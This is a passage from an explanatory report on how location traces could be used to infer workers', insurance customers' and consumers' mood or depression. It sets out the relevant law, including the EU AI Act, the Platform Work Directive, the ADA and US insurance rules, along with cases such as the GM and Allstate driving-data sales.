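| Oregon, Virginia, Connecticut and New Jersey | Banned | Generally needs consent |
| Washington | Allowed if nobody has used the trace to infer health | Needs consent unless necessary for a service Tom requested |

The GDPR and Maryland's law do the most to close the gap because they restrict both the trace and the score and don't depend on a list of places. Washington's act closes it for the score, while the other four states' laws are stronger on the sale of the trace. But all six state laws exclude people acting as employees. If Tom's employer collected the same trace from his work phone and calculated a score for its own use, none of them would protect him, though the GDPR would still apply if he worked in Europe.

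## Assessing use by an employer

Employers can track their staff's location through work phones, company vans and delivery apps. An employer that ran a mood model on this data would have mood scores for people whose pay, shifts and jobs it controls.

### How an employer could get a score

Location tracking at work is well documented. In 2015, a sales executive in California sued her employer, Intermex, alleging that it had fired her for deleting an app that tracked her company phone around the clock. They settled. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy, €5 million, partly for how it handled couriers' locations outside working hours.

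Software that manages staff is also common. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring as a current use.

In at least one documented case, an employer analyzed emotions at work, but it used voice recordings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that in 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analyzing the emotions of employees and customers in these recordings. None of these cases involved a mood score calculated from location. An employer that tracks its staff could easily calculate one, but this shows only that the practice is feasible.

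Wellness programs are another possible source. An employer pays an outside company for an app with exercise challenges or counseling, and often rewards staff who join. If the app records location to count walks, the outside company could calculate mood scores from the location data and give the employer only group averages. But the average of a small group can reveal one person's score. Suppose four couriers at a depot have an average stress score of 50. One of them, Samir, goes on holiday, the other three scores stay the same, and the average falls to 40. His manager can work out that Samir's score was 80.

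An employer has no location traces of job applicants, so it would have to buy them, perhaps by matching a list of applicants with a broker's data.

In a hypothetical case, Samir delivers meals for a firm whose app records his position every few seconds during a shift. The firm calculates how often he stops, how far he strays from the suggested route and how much his pace varies, and combines these into a stress score. But Samir has little control over these measures. The app picks his destinations, restaurants keep him waiting, and a detour around a closed bridge can look like confusion. Saeb et al. found weaker links between movement and depression on weekdays, and a courier's shift is an extreme case of movement dictated by work. To calculate time at home or the variety of places he visits, the firm would have to track Samir in his free time as well.

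### What a score could do to a worker

A score could affect a worker long before anyone considers firing them. If the dispatch software gives Samir fewer orders because it rates him as stressed, he spends more time waiting on street corners, which may raise his score again. He also earns less, which could make him stressed. The score could then appear accurate, although the firm caused the stress by acting on it.

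In hiring, people who are already out of work are most at risk, because a model like Adler and colleagues' overestimates how likely they are to be depressed. With promotion, a manager who sees a high score might decide not to give someone a team to run yet. The manager might even think the decision was kind, and nobody would record the score as the reason for it.

Automated dismissal is already a problem without mood scores. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third had lost access to their account at least once because of an algorithm, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. It is hard to see how Samir could show that he wasn't stressed,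 whereas a courier accused of a fake delivery can produce a photo of the parcel on the doorstep.

During sick leave, the errors could hurt people who really are ill. Someone on leave with depression may go out every day because a therapist advised it. A model could give that person a low depression score because of the outings, and the employer could use the score to question the doctor's note.

### Safety, burnout and support

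Employers have a serious argument for monitoring mental health in jobs where one person can kill many others. In 2015, a Germanwings copilot who had hidden his mental illness from the airline flew his plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

But such cases are extremely rare. Suppose one of an airline's 5,000 pilots is dangerous, and a test always catches that pilot while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others. The airline would have to ground about 250 safe pilots to stop the dangerous one. A location model would do far worse. At the threshold in the earlier example, the weaker model would flag about 1,000 pilots and miss seven in ten of those with depression. Pilots who knew about the tracking would also have a reason to avoid seeing a psychiatrist, or to leave their phones at home when they did. EU airlines now have to give pilots access to a support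 program, which at least makes it easier to admit to a problem.

For drivers and machine operators, the immediate danger is often tiredness. An employer can limit hours, or use a camera that detects closing eyes, without estimating anyone's mood.

A firm doesn't need location traces to prevent burnout, though this sounds like a better use of them. It already knows how many hours Samir works, how many orders he carries and how often he skips a break, so it can spot overwork early and reduce it. Those records show the overwork directly, and he can't be wrongly flagged for having done a 60-hour week. Monitoring may also add to the strain. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The link doesn't prove that monitoring causes exhaustion, because high-pressure workplaces may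 be more likely to monitor people.

European politicians are considering duties on employers that would apply to the work itself. EU law refers only implicitly to psychosocial risks, such as excessive workload and bullying, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In October 2026, Parliament voted 413 to 210 to ask for EU rules on preventing work-related stress and burnout, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs urge EU executive to protect workers from psychosocial risks* (2026) reports. An employer could meet such a duty by hiring more couriers, without scoring any courier's mental state.

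Voluntary support is the easiest use to justify given the model's error rates. If only Samir sees his score, along with a counselor's number, a false alarm takes a few seconds of his time. But the firm could give every courier that number, which would also reach the stressed people the model misses. Workers also can't easily verify that only they see their scores. Samir has to trust a company that can cut his shifts, and its power to do so makes it hard for him to refuse to take part.

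### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. According to the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

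The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published on February 4, 2025, define the workplace broadly enough to include cars, temporary sites, self-employed people and job applicants. Samir's bicycle and contract would therefore not put him outside the ban, but the type of data might. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data. It does so because the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, and the Commission wants the rules to have the same scope.

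The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing and relate to someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The guidelines count gait, typing rhythm, eye movements and heartbeats as biometric data but don't mention location traces. They exclude written text, so software that infers anger from an employee's emails is outside the ban.

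A location trace on its own probably isn't biometric data, so a mood score based only on location probably falls outside the ban. The guidelines describe behavioral biometrics as the way a body moves while performing a task. A GPS fix shows that Samir was outside a bakery at 12:40, but not whether he limped or ran there. His lawyer could still argue that his movements are behavior and that they are distinctive, since a few points are often enough to single out one person's trace. The Commission also says that the Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require data to identify anyone.

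If the firm added Samir's heart rate from a watch, or his gait from the phone's motion sensor, its score might become more accurate but would then very likely be illegal. Without that data, the score might be less reliable but could remain legal, which is odd because doubts about the reliability of emotion recognition are one of the Act's stated reasons for the ban.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. A court could decide that the ban isn't limited to biometric data, since the text of the ban doesn't mention such data. A court could also read the ban more narrowly than the Commission does, because the Act's introductory notes call for interpreting biometric data in light of the GDPR, whose definition is narrower, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

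Stress and depression are not emotions in the everyday sense, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers mood. The guidelines, however, call for a wide reading of "emotions" and state that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work "would remain prohibited" because the medical exception doesn't cover it. General monitoring of stress doesn't qualify for the medical or safety exception either. One of the guidelines' examples creates some doubt, because it says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. But an employer that relied on that example would still have to reconcile it with the sentence that names depression.

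The ban doesn't cover fatigue, because the Act treats it as a physical state. An employer may also measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as near dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the results to judge performance. Samir's firm could point to the dangers of cycling in traffic. It would then have to show that less intrusive measures, such as longer delivery times, wouldn't work, and its delivery targets would make that difficult.

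### A stricter rule for platforms

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, forbids digital labor platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker, or to infer that state or the worker's health from any personal data. Calculating a stress score from a worker's routes is therefore illegal under this rule, whether or not location traces count as biometric data.

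Article 7 has no exception for medical or safety reasons. It also bars platforms from collecting personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, which would remove the evening and weekend data that a depression model needs most. Platforms therefore can't run even a well-meant burnout warning of this kind, but couriers lose little because the scores are so weak.

The rule covers only automated systems, so it doesn't apply to a dispatcher who watches Samir's dot on a map and decides that he seems upset. It also covers only platform work, so a driver who takes a supermarket's own van around the same streets probably has no protection from Article 7. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission hoped to adopt in early December 2026, to give ordinary employees similar rights.

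EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed the date. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries that had implemented it, the same list without Lithuania. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

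These delays matter because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. A courier in Berlin can't yet sue a platform for breaking Article 7. The GDPR still applies, and its rules are stricter if the score counts as health data. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay on a directive protecting whistleblowers.

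Germany also has a problem with subcontractors. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested making platforms employ food couriers directly. If a subcontractor employed Samir and the platform's app tracked him, he might struggle to find out which company had calculated his score.

### Disability law and tracking rules in the United States

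The United States has no federal ban on inferring workers' emotions. The closest protection is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers employers with at least 15 employees and limits what they can find out about health:

- Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination.
- After an offer, it may do both if it treats everyone entering the same type of job alike.
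- Once someone is working, questions about disability and medical examinations must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA at work, defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health. In 2005, a federal appeals court held that the MMPI, a personality test used for promotions, was a medical examination because it was designed in a way that could reveal mental illness. A depression score trained on PHQ-9 answers has an even clearer medical purpose. An employer could argue that it only analyzed records it already had, without asking anyone anything. That argument has some force because Congress wrote the law in 1990 with ordinary questions and tests in mind, but accepting it would let employers avoid the rule by testing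 people without their knowledge.

Samir's firm has a better defense if it labels its score "stress" than if it labels the same number "depression risk". Under EEOC guidance, stress isn't automatically a mental impairment, although it can be related to one.

To show business necessity, an employer generally needs objective evidence that a particular employee's condition makes them dangerous or unable to do the job. A flag that is wrong about most of the people it identifies is poor evidence of either.

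The ADA also protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled. If a manager fires Samir because a score suggests depression, Samir can sue even if the score is wrong and he is healthy. However, the protection doesn't cover impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less. Samir would also first have to discover that the score existed.

A separate exception lets an employer collect medical information through a voluntary wellness program, but the employer may generally receive the results only in a form that doesn't identify anyone. It is unclear how large a reward can be before joining stops being voluntary. The EEOC once allowed rewards of up to 30% of the cost of an employee's own health insurance. A federal court rejected that limit in 2017 because the agency hadn't justified it, and the EEOC withdrew a proposed replacement in 2021.

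These ADA rules protect employees and job applicants. Many American couriers are independent contractors, so the rules generally don't cover them.

State laws on tracking workers mostly require notice, and they have gaps. New Jersey employers must give written notice before tracking a vehicle that an employee uses. But the law defines a tracking device as one whose sole purpose is tracking, so an app that also assigns orders may not count. Connecticut's notice rule covers monitoring on the employer's premises, so it doesn't apply to a courier on the road. California makes it a crime to put a tracker on a vehicle without the owner's consent, but an employer that owns the vehicle can consent itself.

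California's privacy law goes further and covers employees and contractors. Under regulations in force since January 2026, larger businesses must assess the risks of using automated processing to infer workers' mental health from systematic observation. This would at least require Samir's firm to record why it wants the score, though the assessment requirement isn't a ban.

### Samir under each set of rules

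The same stress score, based on location alone, would have a different legal status depending on where Samir works and for whom:

| Samir's job | Can the firm score his stress from his routes? |
|---|---|
| Courier for a food app in Italy | No, under the national version of Article 7 |
| Courier for the same app in Germany | Article 7 doesn't bind the app yet, but the GDPR restricts the score |
| Driver of a supermarket's own van in Italy | The AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply, but the GDPR restricts the score |
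| Employed courier in New Jersey | Possibly, but the ADA limits medical inquiries and protects him if the firm treats him as ill |
| Independent contractor in Texas | Mostly yes |

Even in Italy, the firm could stop calculating stress and rank couriers by how often they pause. If Samir pauses more when he is depressed, he would lose the same shifts, but the firm would have inferred nothing about his mind, so Article 7's ban on inferring emotions might not apply. Discrimination law could still apply. Deliveroo used a ranking that reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike, and a court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that this penalty was unlawful, as Simet and Bacciarelli report.

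## Assessing use by insurers and advertisers

How an insurer could use a mood score depends on what it insures. In the United States, a life insurer can ask about depression on its application form, although an employer may not ask a job applicant about it. Advertisers could use a score to choose whom to show an ad, or when.

### Four kinds of insurance

| Insurance in the US | Can the insurer charge more for poor health? | Where a mood score could enter |
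|---|---|---|
| Health | Mostly not | Reward programs, choosing whom to advertise to |
| Life | Yes | Underwriting, pricing, reward programs |
| Disability | Yes | Underwriting, pricing, disputed claims |
| Car | Prices depend mainly on driving, past claims and personal details | Pricing, as part of a wider risk score |

Underwriting is the decision whether to accept a customer and on what terms.

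Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has allowed health insurers that sell to individuals and small employers to vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, area and the number of people covered. Large employers' plans can't charge one worker more than a colleague for having depression. Most American health plans therefore couldn't legally add the $126 a year from the earlier example, although short-term plans could. In Germany, statutory health insurers charge a share of income, while private ones ask applicants about their health before insuring them.

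A health insurer that can't refuse depressed applicants could still attract fewer of them by showing its ads mainly to people with low depression scores. Its new customers might then cost slightly less on average, and the people who weren't shown the ads would have no rejection to complain about.

Life and disability insurers can charge applicants with depression more or turn them down, if they can justify the decision with figures on risk. Disability insurance replaces part of the income of people who are too ill to work. Depression is a common reason for claims and is hard to verify, and many US policies stop paying claims for mental illness after two years.

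These insurers already have better evidence than a location trace. They can ask applicants about diagnoses and, with permission, check prescription records. A mood score could add information only about people who have never sought treatment or who hide it, and most of its flags would still be wrong.

### From application to claim

Many life insurers accept some applicants without a medical examination and rely instead on databases of prescriptions, driving offenses and credit history. A company could sell insurers mood scores as an additional source, but it would first need the applicants' location traces.

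An insurer could collect location traces itself through a reward program. Since 2018, the US life insurer John Hancock has included the Vitality program with its life policies. The program gives discounts to customers who log exercise on a phone or watch. Counting steps is different from scoring mood, but a similar app with location permission could collect two weeks of movements from someone who joined to earn points for walking.

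A location trace could do the most damage in a disputed claim, because the insurer is examining one person and already has a reason to doubt them. In 2009, CBC News reported that the insurer Manulife had stopped paying Nathalie Blanchard, a Quebec woman on long-term leave for depression. She said Manulife had cited Facebook photos of her on a beach and on a night out. She also said her doctor had advised her to have fun. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of information on sites such as Facebook.

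A location trace would give an insurer daily evidence of a claimant's movements. The pooled correlation between time at home and depression is only 0.10, so a Saturday at the beach says almost nothing about whether a teacher is well enough to teach on Monday. But a claims handler looking for a reason to refuse a claim may use the trip as evidence anyway.

### General Motors

Car insurers have already used movement data that drivers did not know they were sharing. General Motors (GM) collected the data through OnStar, its service for directions and emergency help. From 2020 to 2024, it sold names, contact details, locations and driving records to the data brokers Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). Both brokers wanted to use the data to rate drivers for insurers. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell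 driving or location data.

Many drivers joined GM's Smart Driver program at the dealership while buying a car. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that state attorneys general allege dealerships paid staff bonuses for signing customers up. They also allege that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them. GM later removed these people from the program without telling them, but allegedly left their data with the brokers and insurers.

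GM closed the program in 2024, after *The New York Times* exposed the sales, and has since reached three settlements with regulators:

| Date | Regulator | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | FTC | No sales of location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and consent rules for 20 years |
| May 2026 | California | $12.75 million penalty, a similar five-year ban, and deletion of most stored driving data |
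| October 2026 | 36 states | $220 million, and express consent before collecting or sharing the data |

Consumer reporting agencies compile reports on people for insurers, lenders and employers. *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports the FTC's terms. When California announced its settlement, a court still had to approve it. GM said the October agreement concerns a product it has already ended and reinforces steps it has taken on privacy. A separate lawsuit by Texas is ongoing.

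GM reportedly earned about $20 million from the two brokers. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the 36-state case covers nearly 10.3 million drivers, so GM may have earned only about $2 per driver. The October settlement alone costs GM eleven times its reported revenue from the sales. A company that expected to get caught would not have sold the data for so little, but the sales went on for years before anyone stopped them.

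California's investigators found that GM's sales of driving data had not raised Californians' premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using such data to set rates. The state's privacy law did not prevent the sales, but the limit on insurers probably protected drivers from higher premiums. Michigan has no such limit, and its insurance department told Michigan Public that insurers may use data from third parties.

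According to Washington State's attorney general, insurers could see how often someone drove, when each drive began and ended, and whether the driver braked hard or broke the speed limit. These records could also show when a customer stopped driving to work. Nobody has shown that an insurer used them to estimate mood.

### Allstate and Arity

The data in the GM case came from cars, but the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity allegedly collected theirs from phones. Texas sued both companies in January 2025, in the first lawsuit by a state attorney general under a comprehensive state privacy law. According to the complaint, which WilmerHale summarizes in *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Arity paid app makers millions of dollars to include its SDK, and looked for apps that already used location so that people wouldn't notice anything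 new. The apps included Fuel Rewards and Life360, which families use to see each other's location.

The complaint alleges that the SDK captured data at least every 15 seconds and that the companies built a database covering more than 45 million Americans. Arity then allegedly sold insurers access to people's driving records through a product called ArityIQ. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Allstate and Arity* (2025), Allstate and other insurers consulted the data when someone asked for a quote or renewed a policy, and used it to justify higher premiums.

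Allstate says people see a clear notice and opt in. In the federal class action, it also argued that the drivers had not alleged that it captured their own data or that their premiums had risen. KSL's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* reports that in March 2026, Judge Jeremy Daniel dismissed three of the drivers' 38 claims and let the drivers try to prove the rest. He agreed with Allstate that the complaint gave no premiums from before or after the alleged use of the data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*.

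Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026) reports that the drivers also say the SDK couldn't reliably detect whether the phone's owner was driving. If so, a passenger in a speeding taxi could get a bad driving score. Similarly, a mood model could infer low mood when someone stays at home with flu.

Arity allegedly sold data that included the start and end locations and times of trips. Such data would be more useful for a mood score than most brokers' files. Suppose Ruth, a teacher, drives everywhere. Her phone records a trip from home to school between 7:40 and 8:05 a.m. and a trip back between 4:10 and 4:35 p.m. From those two records, an analyst can calculate that she spent 15 hours and 5 minutes of the day at home. With two weeks of such records, the analyst could calculate her homestay, the number of places she visited and her entropy.

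An insurer with this database could therefore calculate a depression score without buying anything. But the scores in the GM and Allstate cases rated driving, and neither case is evidence that an insurer has calculated or used a mood score.

### Rules on outside data in underwriting

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer that charges a customer more because of a score or other report bought from a consumer reporting agency to tell the customer and name the agency. The customer can then see the report and dispute errors. The insurer generally doesn't have this duty when it calculates a score from its own app's data.

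Colorado has one of the most detailed state rules. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to life, car and health insurers that use outside data about consumers. The definition lists "locations" and any risk score derived from them, so it would cover a mood score. The insurer must:

- keep an inventory of its outside data and models, with the purpose of each
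- ensure that the data are credible, relevant and appropriate for that purpose
- give people the information they need to respond to an adverse decision
- take responsibility for data and models that it buys from other companies

A depression score with an AUC of 0.57 would be hard to defend as credible. But the regulation requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination by race, not by mental health. An insurer could overcharge depressed people of every race equally and pass that test. The model that Adler and colleagues studied might fail, because it overestimated risk for Black people. The three types of insurance the regulation covers do not include disability insurance, where depression matters most.

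The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, has narrowed its plans. Its draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) covered companies supplying data for pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing and fraud detection. Under a July 2026 draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), the first phase would cover only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home policies, and leave life, health and disability insurance for later.

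Data companies would register voluntarily under the July draft, but they would still have a reason to cooperate, because a regulator could forbid insurers to use a model if its maker refused to explain it. The NAIC is also developing questions for examining how insurers use AI, and several states have started or planned trials of these questions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Insurers may use such systems, but the Act requires documentation, human oversight and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Car insurance is not on the Act's high-risk list, but the GDPR's limits on using health data apply to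 every type of insurance.

### Paying for one's own risk, or sharing it

Insurers argue that it is fair for people to pay according to the losses they are likely to cause. If everyone pays the same, careful drivers subsidize reckless ones. In a voluntary market, the low-risk customers may also leave. Suppose an insurer has 900 customers who cost it $300 a year each and 100 who cost $900, and charges all of them the average, $360. If a quarter of the low-risk customers leave, the average rises to $377, which gives the others more reason to leave. Insurers also say that tracking rewards good driving with lower premiums.

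The opposing argument is that people buy insurance to share risks they can't control. The more precisely an insurer sorts its customers, the less risk they share, and those who most need cover pay the most for it. Societies already forbid insurers from using some accurate predictions for this reason. Since a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice took effect, insurers in the EU can't charge men and women different premiums, even though women live longer on average and young men have more car accidents.

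The insurers' argument works much better for driving than for mood, because a driver who pays more for speeding can slow down and make the roads safer, but a customer who pays more for depression can't decide to recover. To lower her premium, she could send her phone out with a friend who walks the dog, or stop seeing her psychiatrist, in which case the insurer's pricing would have made her health worse.

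A poor model also weakens the claim that people would pay for their own risk. In the earlier example, 87% of the flagged customers would pay for an illness they didn't have. An insurer could reply that every price group contains people who will never claim, but those groups usually rest on facts a customer can check, such as age or a past accident.

Pooling also has limits, because if life insurers could not ask about health at all, someone could buy a large policy the week after a terminal diagnosis and other customers would pay for it. This is a good reason to let life insurers ask about depression openly, but not to let them infer it from a location trace, since the applicant may not know about the inference and has no chance to correct it.

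### Reaching people in a presumed state, or at a moment

Arity allegedly sold data to insurers. According to WilmerHale, the complaint alleges that businesses could also use this data to target ads at people based on the places they had visited that day.

Advertisers can buy lists of people likely to be in a particular mental state and target them. *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) describes data broker profiles that sort people into segments such as "likelihood of having anxiety". Like the lists Joanne Kim found on sale, these segments may be based on purchases or web browsing rather than movement.

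Targeting a moment requires less knowledge of the person. A bar can advertise to phones within half a mile on a Friday evening. In 2013, the media agency PHD surveyed American women about when they felt least attractive and found that Monday was a common answer. It recommended timing beauty ads accordingly, which requires only a calendar.

Visits to particular places can reveal a person's state and when they are in it. In 2024, US Senator Ron Wyden described how a broker's data on visitors to abortion clinics had helped a campaign send them targeted misinformation (Techdirt, *Wyden*, 2024).

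### The cancer patients' ads

*Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026), a KFF Health News article, describes Chris McQueen, a San Diego resident who had finished treatment for leukemia about a year and a half earlier. During visits to the oncologist and monthly blood tests, McQueen's phone showed ads for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer treatments and clinics in Mexico. McQueen and other patients suspect that data brokers track their phones to the hospital, infer that they are ill and sell that information to companies with unproven cures.

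It is reasonable to suspect that location data triggered the ads for fake cures in the waiting room, because brokers have sold data on visits to medical buildings, but the timing doesn't show that it did. Someone who has had leukemia has probably searched for symptoms, read about treatments and joined patient groups, and any of these could put them on an advertiser's list. People also look at their phones a lot in waiting rooms, and an ad for a fake cure is more memorable there than at home.

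Patients could help separate the explanations by carrying two new phones with the same apps and no search history, one with location switched off, and recording the ads on each for a month. If only the phone that shared its location showed cancer ads, that would be good evidence of targeting by place. The advertiser's campaign settings would be better evidence, but patients rarely see them.

McQueen fears that some people will try an untested treatment instead of following their oncologist's advice, a harm that doesn't depend on how the advertiser found them. In the same article, which The Gilmer Mirror reprinted, advertising trade groups defend targeting in general, saying that it saves people time and pays for free apps. Jim Potter of 4As Health, part of an association of advertising agencies, wants a national privacy law that prevents harmful or unexpected uses of data without blocking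 services that people want.

### Facebook's document on insecure teenagers

The best-known document on advertising and mood concerns Facebook activity, not location. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on the leaked 23-page document, which two Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for a major bank. According to the newspaper, it described how Facebook could work out from posts and photos when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure", and referred to moments when they needed "a confidence boost". The data covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand, some of them still in high school.

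Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. The research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Facebook admitted that the work had not gone through its usual review process.

The document shows that Facebook staff had analyzed teenagers' emotions and presented the results to an advertiser, but not that any teenager saw an ad because she felt useless. In April 2025, the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called her testimony "divorced from reality".

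The documented cases of targeting by location relied on places people had visited, while Facebook's analysis of emotions used posts and photos. It is technically feasible for an advertiser to combine the two ideas and show ads to people whose shrinking routines suggest depression, but none of these cases involved that.

### Does psychological targeting sell more?

The main field experiment is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, which Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. It tested targeting by personality, which is fairly stable, rather than by mood. In one part, the researchers ran Facebook ads for a British beauty retailer. They used the pages people had liked to pick an extraverted and an introverted audience, and wrote an ad for each. The extraverts' ad had the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the introverts'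 had "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each audience saw both kinds of ad.

People were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something when the ad matched their presumed personality. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, matching produced roughly 80 extra purchases. That could be worthwhile for a retailer that was going to advertise anyway, but the effect is much too small to be called control over what people do.

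Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the comparison wasn't a proper randomized experiment. Facebook's software selects who within an audience sees each ad, favoring people who are predicted to respond. The extraverts who saw the matching ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other ad, for instance by being keener shoppers. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain the pattern across their three experiments. They may be right, but without random assignment the size of the effect remains uncertain.

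Even if the effect is real, a weak mood score would lose most of it. Suppose an ad written for depressed people leads to 15 purchases per 100,000 depressed people who see it and 10 per 100,000 others. In an audience where 10% are depressed, the ad produces 10.5 purchases per 100,000. In the group flagged by the weaker model from the earlier example, about 13% are depressed, and the figure rises to 10.7. Tracking everyone for two weeks would therefore raise the advertiser's purchase rate by less than 2%.

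The gain would be larger for a product that hardly anyone else wants, such as a fake cure for depression. A more accurate list would also increase the gain, and a broker's record of clinic visits may be more accurate than any mood score. The weak evidence on mood targeting therefore should not much reassure people like McQueen.

### Rules for ads and prices

In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data, even with the user's consent. In 2024, after civil society groups complained, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by the LinkedIn groups they belong to, which can reveal their religion or health, for example. The Act also bars platforms from showing profiling-based ads to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, which would today cover a campaign aimed at insecure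 teenagers.

A depression score very probably counts as special category data, so a social network can't use one to choose ads, but a "bored" or "had a bad day" score may not count. The ban covers only online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that spread their users' content to the public. An ordinary weather app isn't one, so an ad inside it would fall under the GDPR's consent rules instead.

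The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system seriously distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could well cover a casino app that sends free bets after midnight to people with high depression scores, because long-term depression may count as a disability and gambling losses can ruin a person. It almost certainly would not cover a shampoo company that targeted people having a bad week.

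A company could also use a mood score to set prices. In 2016, Uber's head of economic research, Keith Chen, said that people with a nearly empty phone battery were more willing to accept higher fares, and that Uber did not use this in its pricing. A delivery app could discover that people who have stayed in for three days will pay more for dinner. No one has shown that a company uses location patterns to raise prices in this way.

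Connecticut and Maryland have banned businesses from using consumers' personal data to set personalized prices, and New York is trying to do the same, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Leapfrog California on Privacy Law* (2026). In August 2026, the FTC warned retailers about using private data to raise prices. A ban on personalized prices can protect people whatever the source of the data, and the customer doesn't have to prove that the score was about health. A shop might try to get around the ban by raising the price for everyone and then sending a discount code to all customers except those it expects to pay the full price, so the protection depends partly on how the law treats discounts.

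## Reducing the risk in design and use

A privacy measure can hide where someone has been and still let an analyst infer how they feel. An analyst who can't tell whether Maya, the office worker from the earlier example, lives in Bristol or Berlin can still see her time at home rise from 60% to 90% and calculate a mood score from it. Most privacy techniques for location data hide places but leave patterns intact, so anyone choosing a measure needs to check both whether it hides the places a person visits and whether it stops someone from scoring their mood.

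### Collecting less

The most effective way to prevent people from inferring places or moods from location traces is not to record location at all. A clinic may lose little by this, because it can ask patients about their symptoms directly.

Even when a user refuses location permission, apps and the SDKs inside them can estimate a phone's rough position from its internet address, which they can do without any permission, according to EFF's *Developers Beware Ad Libraries Betray Your Users Location Privacy* (2026). The estimate usually isn't precise enough to identify a clinic, but a series of addresses may show when a phone switches between a home and an office network.

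An app that does need location can often use an approximate one. With precise permission, an app can locate a phone to within about 160 feet (50 meters), and sometimes within 10 feet, while approximate permission gives an area of about 1.2 square miles. In a city, that area contains thousands of addresses, so a visit to a psychiatrist is hard to pick out, but in the countryside a hospital may be the only reason anyone goes there. Android used to round approximate locations to a fixed grid 2 km wide, and in thinly populated areas a grid square might contain only a few users. Clifford and Rulhania (2026) announced in *Redefining Location Privacy* that Android 17 would use larger areas where fewer people live.

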